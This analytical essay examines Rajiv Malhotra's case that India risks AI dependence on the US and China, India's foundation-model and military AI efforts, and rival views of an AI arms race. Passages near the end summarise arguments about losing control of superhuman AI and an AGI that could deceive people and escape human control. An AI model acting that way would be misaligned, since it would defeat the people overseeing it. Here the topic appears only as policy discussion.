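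The analogy also obscures the fact that the contractors are Indian companies, such as Tata Consultancy Services, which did build up equity and could have spent it on research. Malhotra made a better complaint on the panel, that they reinvested too little of their profit. Lan agrees, writing that much of the growth in exports goes to profits and shareholders. Lan may be inclined to point out India's problems, since he works for a Chinese foreign ministry think tank and was writing in a state newspaper, but Malhotra had made the same criticism five years earlier.

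### Talent, separate research and the ten-year lag

Malhotra says India's brightest engineers emigrate or work for foreign companies in India, while most of the rest do mundane work. Suri's evidence broadly supports him. India has the second-largest community of developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, but most of its AI workers are in the lower tier, managing projects and implementing other people's systems. In 2019 nearly all of India's top AI researchers left the country, but by 2022 almost 20% were staying.

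When promising Indian companies do appear, foreign firms tend to buy them. *Why India Should Increase its AI Budget* cites Halli Labs and Sigmoid Labs, two AI start-ups that Google acquired. Malhotra lists Flipkart among the foreign giants that dominate India. Two Indians founded it in Bangalore, but Walmart bought control in 2018.

Malhotra complains that India's army, universities and companies work separately and that their research is too small in scale. Students in India rarely get the chance he had in America to work on a large defence project. He criticises the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's weapons developer, for using its resources to make products instead of coordinating research by others, as DARPA does.

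He says all this has left India about ten years behind. Taken literally, that would have put Indian AI in 2021 at the level of 2011, before the deep learning boom. But Indian engineers were using much newer methods, because researchers elsewhere had published them openly. In chips, the gap may be more than ten years. The factory Tata is building in Gujarat will make chips with features of 28 nanometres or larger, a technology that leading manufacturers introduced around 2011.

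### Where his figures come from

On the panel, Malhotra supported his diagnosis with forecasts and statistics from two main sources. The first is *Sizing the Prize*, a 2017 report by PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) and the source of the $16 trillion forecast that he also used for China. PwC's table assigns $1.2 trillion of this to Africa, Oceania and the less developed Asian markets, a group that includes India, though Banerjea's summary can be read as giving the whole $1.2 trillion to India.

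PwC modelled how much larger each economy would be with AI than without it. Most of the gain came from consumers buying better and more personalised products, and the rest from higher productivity. PwC did not factor in who owns the technology, so its forecast is odd evidence for the dangers of dependence. The forecast also predates ChatGPT by five years.

The second source is the United Nations. Malhotra said that the United States and China together had 75% of blockchain patents, 75% of the cloud computing market and 90% of the market value of the 70 largest digital platforms. These figures match the 2019 *Digital Economy Report* by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. He added that the two countries and Japan made 80% of AI patent filings, a figure that appears to come from the UN's patent agency.

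| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents | Where inventors or companies file | Whether the patents are any good, and research that people publish without patenting |
| Blockchain patents | Filings in a different technology | Almost everything about AI |
| Cloud market | Sales by American and Chinese providers | How quickly customers could move elsewhere |
| Platform value | What investors expect companies to earn | Influence over governments or users |

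The cloud figure supports Malhotra's argument best, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer. Some Indian evidence supports the same point. At the conference ThePrint covered, Sandeep Shukla, who directs a technology institute in Hyderabad, said that an estimated 60% to 70% of Indian government data was on international servers. An analysis by the investment firm Bernstein, reported on Magzter, found that India owns little of its digital infrastructure apart from its public systems, such as those for national identity and payments.

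### What Malhotra wants India to do

Malhotra wants a national AI organisation on the scale of the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), led by someone of the stature of Vikram Sarabhai, who founded the space programme, or Homi Bhabha, who founded the nuclear one. He wants the defence ministry to fund research at universities and companies through large grants and contracts, as the Pentagon does. He also wants India to stop giving its data away.

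History offers some support for the first idea. In the 1980s the United States refused to sell India a Cray supercomputer for research. The government set up a new organisation under Vijay Bhatkar, who later endorsed Malhotra's book, and by 1991 it had built a supercomputer called PARAM. Its processors were British, so India still depended on a foreign supplier. Rocket engines took longer. In 1993 American pressure stopped Russia from sharing the technology for a powerful upper-stage engine, and ISRO did not successfully fly an Indian one until 2014.

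India spends much less on AI than on space. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme, has 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.3 billion) for five years, so its yearly budget is about a sixth of ISRO's. At its 2025 rate, Microsoft would spend the five-year budget in six days.

Malhotra thinks data should be treated like medicinal plants, because it is the raw material for algorithms. If a drug company develops a medicine from a plant that a community has long used, the community can claim a share of the proceeds. He also wants the government to invite Indian universities to bid for work that it now gives to foreigners.

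In the 1990s a research institute in Kerala made such a deal over a plant. It agreed to give the Kani people half of what it earned from licensing a herbal drug, because Kani guides had shown its scientists the plant. Data is harder to price, because a language model learns from billions of pages and nobody can say how much any one of them contributed. Suri also points out that large technology companies can simply collect Indian-language text from the public internet. Charging for data would hurt Indian developers too. Sarvam AI, one of the country's best-funded AI start-ups, already had so little good Indian data that it trained its models partly on synthetic text.

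### What India has built

The government has started to do some of what Malhotra asked for. In July 2026 the IT minister told Parliament that the government had chosen 20 proposals for Indian foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers build applications on. According to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026), the proposals include two models by Sarvam, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers set during training.

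On 26 November the government launched another, Chariot-1, which a start-up trained from scratch in India. *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it has 11 billion parameters and that two Stanford graduates founded the start-up earlier in the year. Chariot-1 is small, but its developers worked on a problem that American companies have neglected. Language models process text in fragments called tokens, and usually need many more for Hindi or Tamil than for English, which makes Indian languages slower and more expensive to process. Chariot's team mapped 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto a shared alphabet of 350 letters. *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that this alphabet needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's method, and that models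 using it performed 5% to 8% better in Indian languages for the same computing power.

India is still very short of computing power. The mission had just over 38,000 AI chips in June 2026. Even if each matched an H100, the national pool would have less than half the computing power of the Horinger site in China. The government has approved 9.3 million hours of chip time for 237 projects. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million hours for the final training of its V3 model in 2024, so all those projects together have enough for roughly three such runs. The chips are also foreign, but relying on them is still safer than renting a foreign model, because chips in an Indian data centre keep working if Washington blocks the next delivery.

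ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) notes that India ranks third in the world on Stanford University's index of national AI activity. In the 2025 edition, however, India scored only about 22 out of 100, compared with 37 for China and 79 for the United States.

### AI in the Indian armed forces

India's armed forces have gone further in using AI than Malhotra's picture of isolated research suggests. *AI in Modern Warfare* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the army bought its first offensive drone swarm in February 2023. The swarm was developed with help from a Bangalore start-up and can reportedly hit targets at least 50 kilometres inside enemy territory. A general has said that predictive AI tools helped the army counter Chinese troops in the Yangtse sector of the disputed border in December 2022.

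The largest test was Operation Sindoor, India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025. Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni, who then ran the army's information systems, said that AI tools had improved surveillance, intelligence and precision targeting. One system collated electronic intelligence, and another, Trinetra, gave commanders a single picture of the battlefield. Sahni was describing his own department's work, and outsiders can't tell how much difference the tools made. Joshi also finds that the army, navy and air force have not fully integrated their systems, so an AI model can't check one service's data against another's, a problem similar to the separate research Malhotra complains about.

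Sindoor also complicates his view of Pakistan as a Chinese colony. American officials told Reuters that Pakistan had used Chinese-made J-10 fighters to shoot down at least two Indian aircraft. Pakistan depends heavily on China for weapons, and those weapons made it stronger in that battle. The dependence would weaken Pakistan later if China ever withheld spare parts or updates.

### Build or adapt?

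Many Indian analysts share Malhotra's fear of dependence but not his remedy. One essay in *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, argues that India should become good at something other countries need, such as packaging and testing processors, and use that as leverage, rather than attempt a "sovereignty moonshot" in computing. Joshi thinks competing with China across all of AI is unrealistic and wants the armed forces to pick a few areas. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa has argued that future growth in AI depends on smaller, specialised models. *Become creators, not just consumers of tech* (Hindustan Times, 2026) contrasts this with the view of Vinod Dham, who helped design Intel's Pentium chip, that breakthroughs require mastering foundation models first.

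Adapting models is much cheaper than training the best ones, and it lets India spend its money on farming, health care or translation. Developers can download open models such as DeepSeek's and run them on Indian computers, where no foreign company can switch them off. Amit Shukla objects that companies won't go on spending billions of dollars on models and giving them away. If they stop, Indian companies will keep the models they have but fall further behind each year.

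This debate also offers the best way to reconcile Malhotra's view that catching up is "virtually impossible" with his promise that India could leap ahead by ten to twenty years. Countries do sometimes leap ahead in using a technology, because they have no older system to replace. India did so with payments when it launched the Unified Payments Interface in 2016, which lets people send money instantly between bank accounts by phone. Hundreds of millions of Indians who never had a credit card now use it. An Indian organisation runs the network, but most payments go through two apps, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe.

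That is only half a success by Malhotra's standard of ownership. But India controls the part hardest to replace, and if either American company left, users could move to another app. Malhotra also allows for some compromise, since he told the panel that India could develop its own systems through joint collaborations. Losing a chatbot for three weeks is a nuisance for a business that can switch to a rival, but an army can't change its targeting software during a war. The case for building at home is therefore strongest in defence and essential government services, and much weaker for most of the economy.

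## How his account compares with other analyses of an AI arms race

Malhotra describes AI as a race between the United States and China for a single prize. In a June 2021 essay for Indian Defence Review, he calls AI "the prized summit to be conquered" and says China is using it to leapfrog the United States and dominate the world. Other analysts disagree with him, and with each other, about whether such a race exists, what would decide it, what a country like India can do about it, and what the main danger is.

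### Is it an arms race?

In an AI arms race, rival states speed up AI development, especially military AI, because they fear falling behind each other. In 2018, a member of the Indian defence ministry's AI taskforce wrote in Swarajya that strategic competition was growing but was not yet an arms race. The Carnegie Endowment republished the article, *India Should Be Ready To Reap Military Potential Of AI*, as the writer's personal view. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race* (2019), Pascal and Hwang thought a mix of competition and cooperation with China would serve American interests better than racing.

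Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thought military AI spending was far too small to count as an arms race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) uses a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace. Military spending normally grows by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race two rivals push each other's spending up by more than 10% a year. One estimate put the Pentagon's AI research at $5 billion in the 2020 financial year, about 0.7% of its budget.

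But Wallace's test is about growth, and the 0.7% figure is a share. According to Banerjea's summary, Bahadur told the 2021 panel that the Pentagon's unclassified AI spending had risen from $600 million in 2016 to $2.5 billion in 2021, or about 33% a year. The AI budget alone would easily pass the test, but Wallace meant the whole defence budget, and spending on new technologies often grows fast from a small base.

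Military AI has become a bigger business since then. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* describes the leading AI companies as firms that don't build weapons, but several now have contracts to adapt their models for national security. According to ORF Middle East, Frank Kendall, then US Air Force Secretary, called the rivalry with China a technology-driven arms race. The rivalry still isn't clearly an arms race by Wallace's standard. The White House sought a 13% rise in defence spending for 2026, but China's official defence budget has been growing by about 7% a year, and both countries spend most of that money on things other than AI.

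### Scharre: the danger of believing in a race

Scharre accepts that countries may be racing to adopt AI across their industries and that early adopters could gain a lot of power. He notes that India, including what are now Pakistan and Bangladesh, and Europe each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output in 1790, but by 1900 Europe had 62% and India less than 2%. This evidence would fit well in Malhotra's book, which compares China's rise through AI with Britain's through the Industrial Revolution. The comparison slightly overstates the role of technology, since the East India Company took control of Bengal after 1757, before Britain had many factories.

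Malhotra worries that India will fall behind, while Scharre wrote in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the real danger for each country is that belief in a race will make everyone rush out unsafe systems.

He calls the underlying problem a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. If an army automates its decisions to react faster, its rival feels exposed and automates too. Neither gains an advantage, and both end up with forces that fight faster than their commanders can follow. High-speed trading has caused similar trouble, with prices crashing within minutes, but a regulator can suspend trading, while nobody has the authority to suspend fighting between two countries at war.

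Haste also leads armed forces to skimp on testing. Under schedule pressure, the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. Scharre expects machine learning to be harder to test, because it can fail in ways that engineers have not seen before. Slow bureaucracy does not prevent this haste. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

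Scharre's 2023 book, *Four Battlegrounds*, is more concerned with winning. The review *Reimagining Democracy's Defense* quotes him describing a race to lead in AI and "write the rules of the next century", and notes that he avoids the term "arms race". His four battlegrounds are data, compute, talent and institutions, meaning the organisations that turn the first three into usable power. These are ingredients of success in AI, while Malhotra's five battlegrounds are parts of life that AI disrupts. Malhotra's list of what a country needs to catch up is much closer to Scharre's four.

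### Ding: using AI matters more than inventing it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that when technologies are useful in almost every industry, as electricity and computers are, the country that spreads them most widely through its economy gains the most over several decades. That is not necessarily the country with the best inventions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy because machine tools and standardised parts spread through American manufacturing. Japan dominated memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American businesses made wider use of computers.

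In both cases, Ding says, the United States had trained large numbers of ordinary engineers. By that reasoning, the Indian workers whose jobs Malhotra calls mundane are the people a country needs most. Many of them work for American clients, however, so American companies get much of the benefit. Malhotra's complaint about labour arbitrage still holds, but the remedy might be for Indian factories and hospitals to hire these engineers, which would cost less than training a leading model.

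Ding's theory is about economic growth over decades, and it explains little about a supplier cutting off a customer overnight, as happened to foreign users of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. His historical cases also involve technologies that were of little use in inventing their successors. If AI can do AI research, a small lead might grow much faster than Germany's lead in chemistry did.

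### Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang: sabotaging the leader

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from that possibility. It is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They reason that no great power could let a rival build an AI far more capable than humans. The rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of it, in which case everyone might suffer. They therefore expect other states to sabotage the project, first by spying on it and hacking its training runs, and if necessary by bombing its data centres.

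The three writers call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want the United States to rely on it instead of a crash programme to build superintelligence first. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and America to make more of its own chips. Schmidt, whose government role Malhotra had pointed to in 2021, was now arguing against trying to win the contest with China outright.

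Deterrence of this kind looks less stable than nuclear deterrence. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a government would have to guess how close a foreign laboratory was to a breakthrough. If it guessed wrong, it might bomb another country's data centre to prevent a breakthrough that was years away. India would have little influence, because threatening American or Chinese data centres would be reckless for a country that depends on both for technology.

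### Sawhney: a war that India loses

Pravin Sawhney, a former Indian army officer who edits the defence magazine *FORCE*, fears an Indian defeat on the battlefield. *The Last War* (2022) opens with an imagined Chinese attack on 22 February 2024. In the extract published by Scroll, the prime minister's office loses its internet and telephones, and the navy loses contact with an aircraft carrier. China is angry that India invited the Dalai Lama to its Republic Day parade, but Indian generals have assumed that it would not risk a war that might end in stalemate. According to Datta's summary in *India's China war*, swarms of bee-sized drones then attack Indian troops, robots invade Ladakh and Arunachal Pradesh, and China takes both within about a week.

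Datta finds this "entirely credible" because most of the technologies existed when Sawhney was writing. But an invasion needs them all to work together, in thin air that reduces a small drone's lift and cold that drains its battery. Some of the evidence is also weak. Datta repeats a report that China used microwave weapons on Indian soldiers in the Himalayas, and cites Sawhney as saying that India is tight-lipped about it, but the Indian Army publicly called the story fake in November 2020.

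No war broke out in 2024. When India's prime minister visited Arunachal Pradesh that March, China made a diplomatic protest, and in October the two countries agreed on patrols along part of the border. These events suggest that Beijing is harder to provoke than Sawhney assumes in his story, though they don't show what China's armed forces could do.

Sawhney advises India to keep the peace with China and Pakistan, avoid a provocative alliance with the Quad (India's partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia), and use the time to develop military technology at home. Malhotra shares Sawhney's fear and writes in Indian Defence Review that India might face Pakistani soldiers equipped with Chinese AI. He also points out that guarding long borders takes so many soldiers that little money remains for research. He says much less than Sawhney about using diplomacy to gain time.

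### Where Malhotra fits

| | Does anyone win? | What decides it? | What can middle powers do? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malhotra | The United States or China | Ownership of technology and data | Build their own AI | Becoming a digital colony |
| Scharre | One country may lead, but haste could hurt everyone | Data, compute, talent and institutions | Test weapons properly and urge others to do so | Unsafe weapons and wars too fast to control |
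| Ding | The country that uses AI most widely | Spread through the economy | Train many engineers and adopt AI early | Chasing inventions that few businesses use |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Nobody, if deterrence holds | The threat of sabotage | Help to control chips | One state's monopoly, or loss of control over AI |
| Sawhney | China, in a war with India | Military doctrine and industrial strength | Keep the peace and build up technology | Sudden military defeat |

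Malhotra and Scharre both consider talent, institutions and close ties between the armed forces and industry important. But Malhotra wants institutions mainly to coordinate research, while Scharre also wants them to stop bad weapons from reaching soldiers. The 2018 Swarajya article supports Malhotra's diagnosis, noting that India had no company like Google or Alibaba to pay for advanced research. It adds that the defence ministry's purchasing rules were too rigid for a fast-moving technology.

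Malhotra adds the viewpoint of a country that the United States or China might end up ruling. Scharre and *Superintelligence Strategy* mostly focus on what the United States should do. Malhotra asks what would happen to everyone else, and compares China's railways, ports and digital networks abroad with the roads that Rome used to control its empire.

Malhotra also treats culture and data as strategic assets. In a passage that Lokmat Times quotes, he writes that foreign-funded groups, which he calls "breaking India forces", use Indian data to build psychological models for stirring up social divisions. The Indian military now worries about a similar threat, which it calls cognitive warfare. In *The Future of Warfare*, a paper for the Indian military think tank CENJOWS, retired lieutenant general Shivane (2026) describes deepfakes aimed at Indian commanders and politicians and wants the armed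 forces to treat the human mind as a sixth domain of war. Neither man shows how much such campaigns change what Indians believe.

Malhotra is more ambitious than most about what India can afford. Shivane puts India's budget for military AI projects at 100 crore rupees (about $12 million) a year, roughly one four-hundredth of the American figure Scharre used for 2020. Pant (2026) says in *The Great AI Race* that India can't match American or Chinese investment and should find partners without joining either bloc. The head of the government's IndiaAI Mission told Sharma (2026), in *Not in AGI race, sovereignty is our aim*, that India is not competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.

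### Accidents, escalation and loss of control

Malhotra's essay makes AI weapons sound very reliable. In it, a pilot turns one fighter into a squadron of drones at the push of a button, and robot soldiers outperform humans on rough ground. He says AI systems will analyse complex situations and act independently, but doesn't discuss what happens when they make mistakes. When he writes about losing control, he usually means that people are handing their choices to technology companies. Pannu did raise the military risk on the 2021 panel, saying that a self-learning machine could be devastating if nobody could control it properly, and that the chances of an accident were very high.

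India has particular reason to worry about this because it borders two nuclear powers. The Sunday Guardian's *New arms race* describes a possible "flash war", in which rival drone swarms or missile defences misread each other and start a cascade of attacks before any human can step in. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Scharre, recalls the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whose computer showed five American missiles approaching in 1983. He decided it was a false alarm because a real attack would have involved far more missiles.

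South Asia had its own scare in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile that landed about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan. India took two days to admit it, and Pakistan did not retaliate. AI was not involved, but a system programmed to strike back immediately could have turned the mistake into a war.

Shivane explains why armies might build such systems anyway. Each power would like everyone's autonomous weapons to stay under human control, but fears losing to a rival that removes the human, so they all gradually loosen their rules. He wants India to set thresholds above which a human must approve an attack, give commanders time to think, and hold regular exercises without autonomous systems so that officers keep their skills. These proposals seem at odds with his claim that human control is becoming "functionally impossible". Some of his technical evidence for that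 claim comes from LinkedIn posts. His safeguards could work for a planned strike, but not for shooting down incoming rockets, where seconds count and armed forces already rely on automation.

*Dealing With the Artificial General Intelligence Brahmastra* (Chadha, 2026) considers a more distant danger. Chadha, a retired colonel, compares AGI to the Brahmastra, the most powerful weapon in the Indian epics. In the *Mahabharata*, Arjuna and Ashwatthama both launch one, but only Arjuna knows how to call it back. Chadha fears that AGI could improve itself, deceive people and escape human control. Malhotra uses the same epic to show that persuasion fails without force, while Chadha uses it to show that the pursuit of victory can ruin everyone, which is closer to how the story ends.

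### India and the rules for autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their expert group has agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons. Campaigners told the Carnegie Endowment (2024) that states developing such weapons had used the need for consensus to block binding rules. *Military AI and Autonomous Weapons* (Bhatt and Mohan, 2025) says the talks stalled over definitions, the human's role, and whether rules should be voluntary. *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms in the Age of LAWS* (Madhavan, 2025) points out that armed forces around the world already use autonomous functions, so a treaty would have to separate the acceptable ones from the rest.

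India chaired the expert group in 2017 and 2018 and still prefers it to rival efforts at a treaty, according to a second Carnegie Endowment paper (2024). In December 2023, India was one of four countries that voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 152 supported. India has military reasons not to rule out such weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) noted that they could guard its mountainous borders with fewer casualties and strengthen its arms industry. Pakistan, its weaker neighbour, was calling for a pre-emptive ban.

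In November 2026 Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit machines' ability to kill without human control. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules. The proposal failed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, and that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language.

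Efforts to control more general AI are at an earlier stage. Small Wars Journal (2026) published a call for states to cooperate on AGI instead of competing over it. Chadha wants India to lead an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and checks whether countries follow them.

### Can a weak state shape the rules?

Malhotra could reply that a weak state cannot shape rules it has no power to enforce, since he holds that soft power depends on hard power. The failure in Geneva supports this reply. BasisPoint Insight's *Time to Launch Strategic AI Limitation Talks* similarly argues that other countries must have capable AI models of their own before they can push the United States and China into limiting theirs.

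India's nuclear history is the best evidence for this reply. India campaigned for disarmament from the 1950s, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognized only countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers. India refused to sign and tested its own bombs in 1974 and 1998. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports gave it a special exemption, which they probably would not have given a country that had only campaigned for disarmament.

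The Financial Action Task Force is a more mixed example. Its warnings hurt because banks avoid the countries it lists, so it depends on the financial power of rich states. An equivalent body for AI would need something to withhold, most obviously chips, and the United States controls the best ones. But a country can sometimes get others to enforce rules that suit it. India lobbied the task force to keep pressure on Pakistan, which spent four years on its "grey list" from 2018.

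Rules to prevent accidents need much less enforcement, because both sides lose if either breaks them. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them, and they continued after the fighting of May 2025. Under a 2005 agreement, they also warn each other before testing ballistic missiles. That agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos, or autonomous drones, but the two governments could add both without asking Washington or Beijing.
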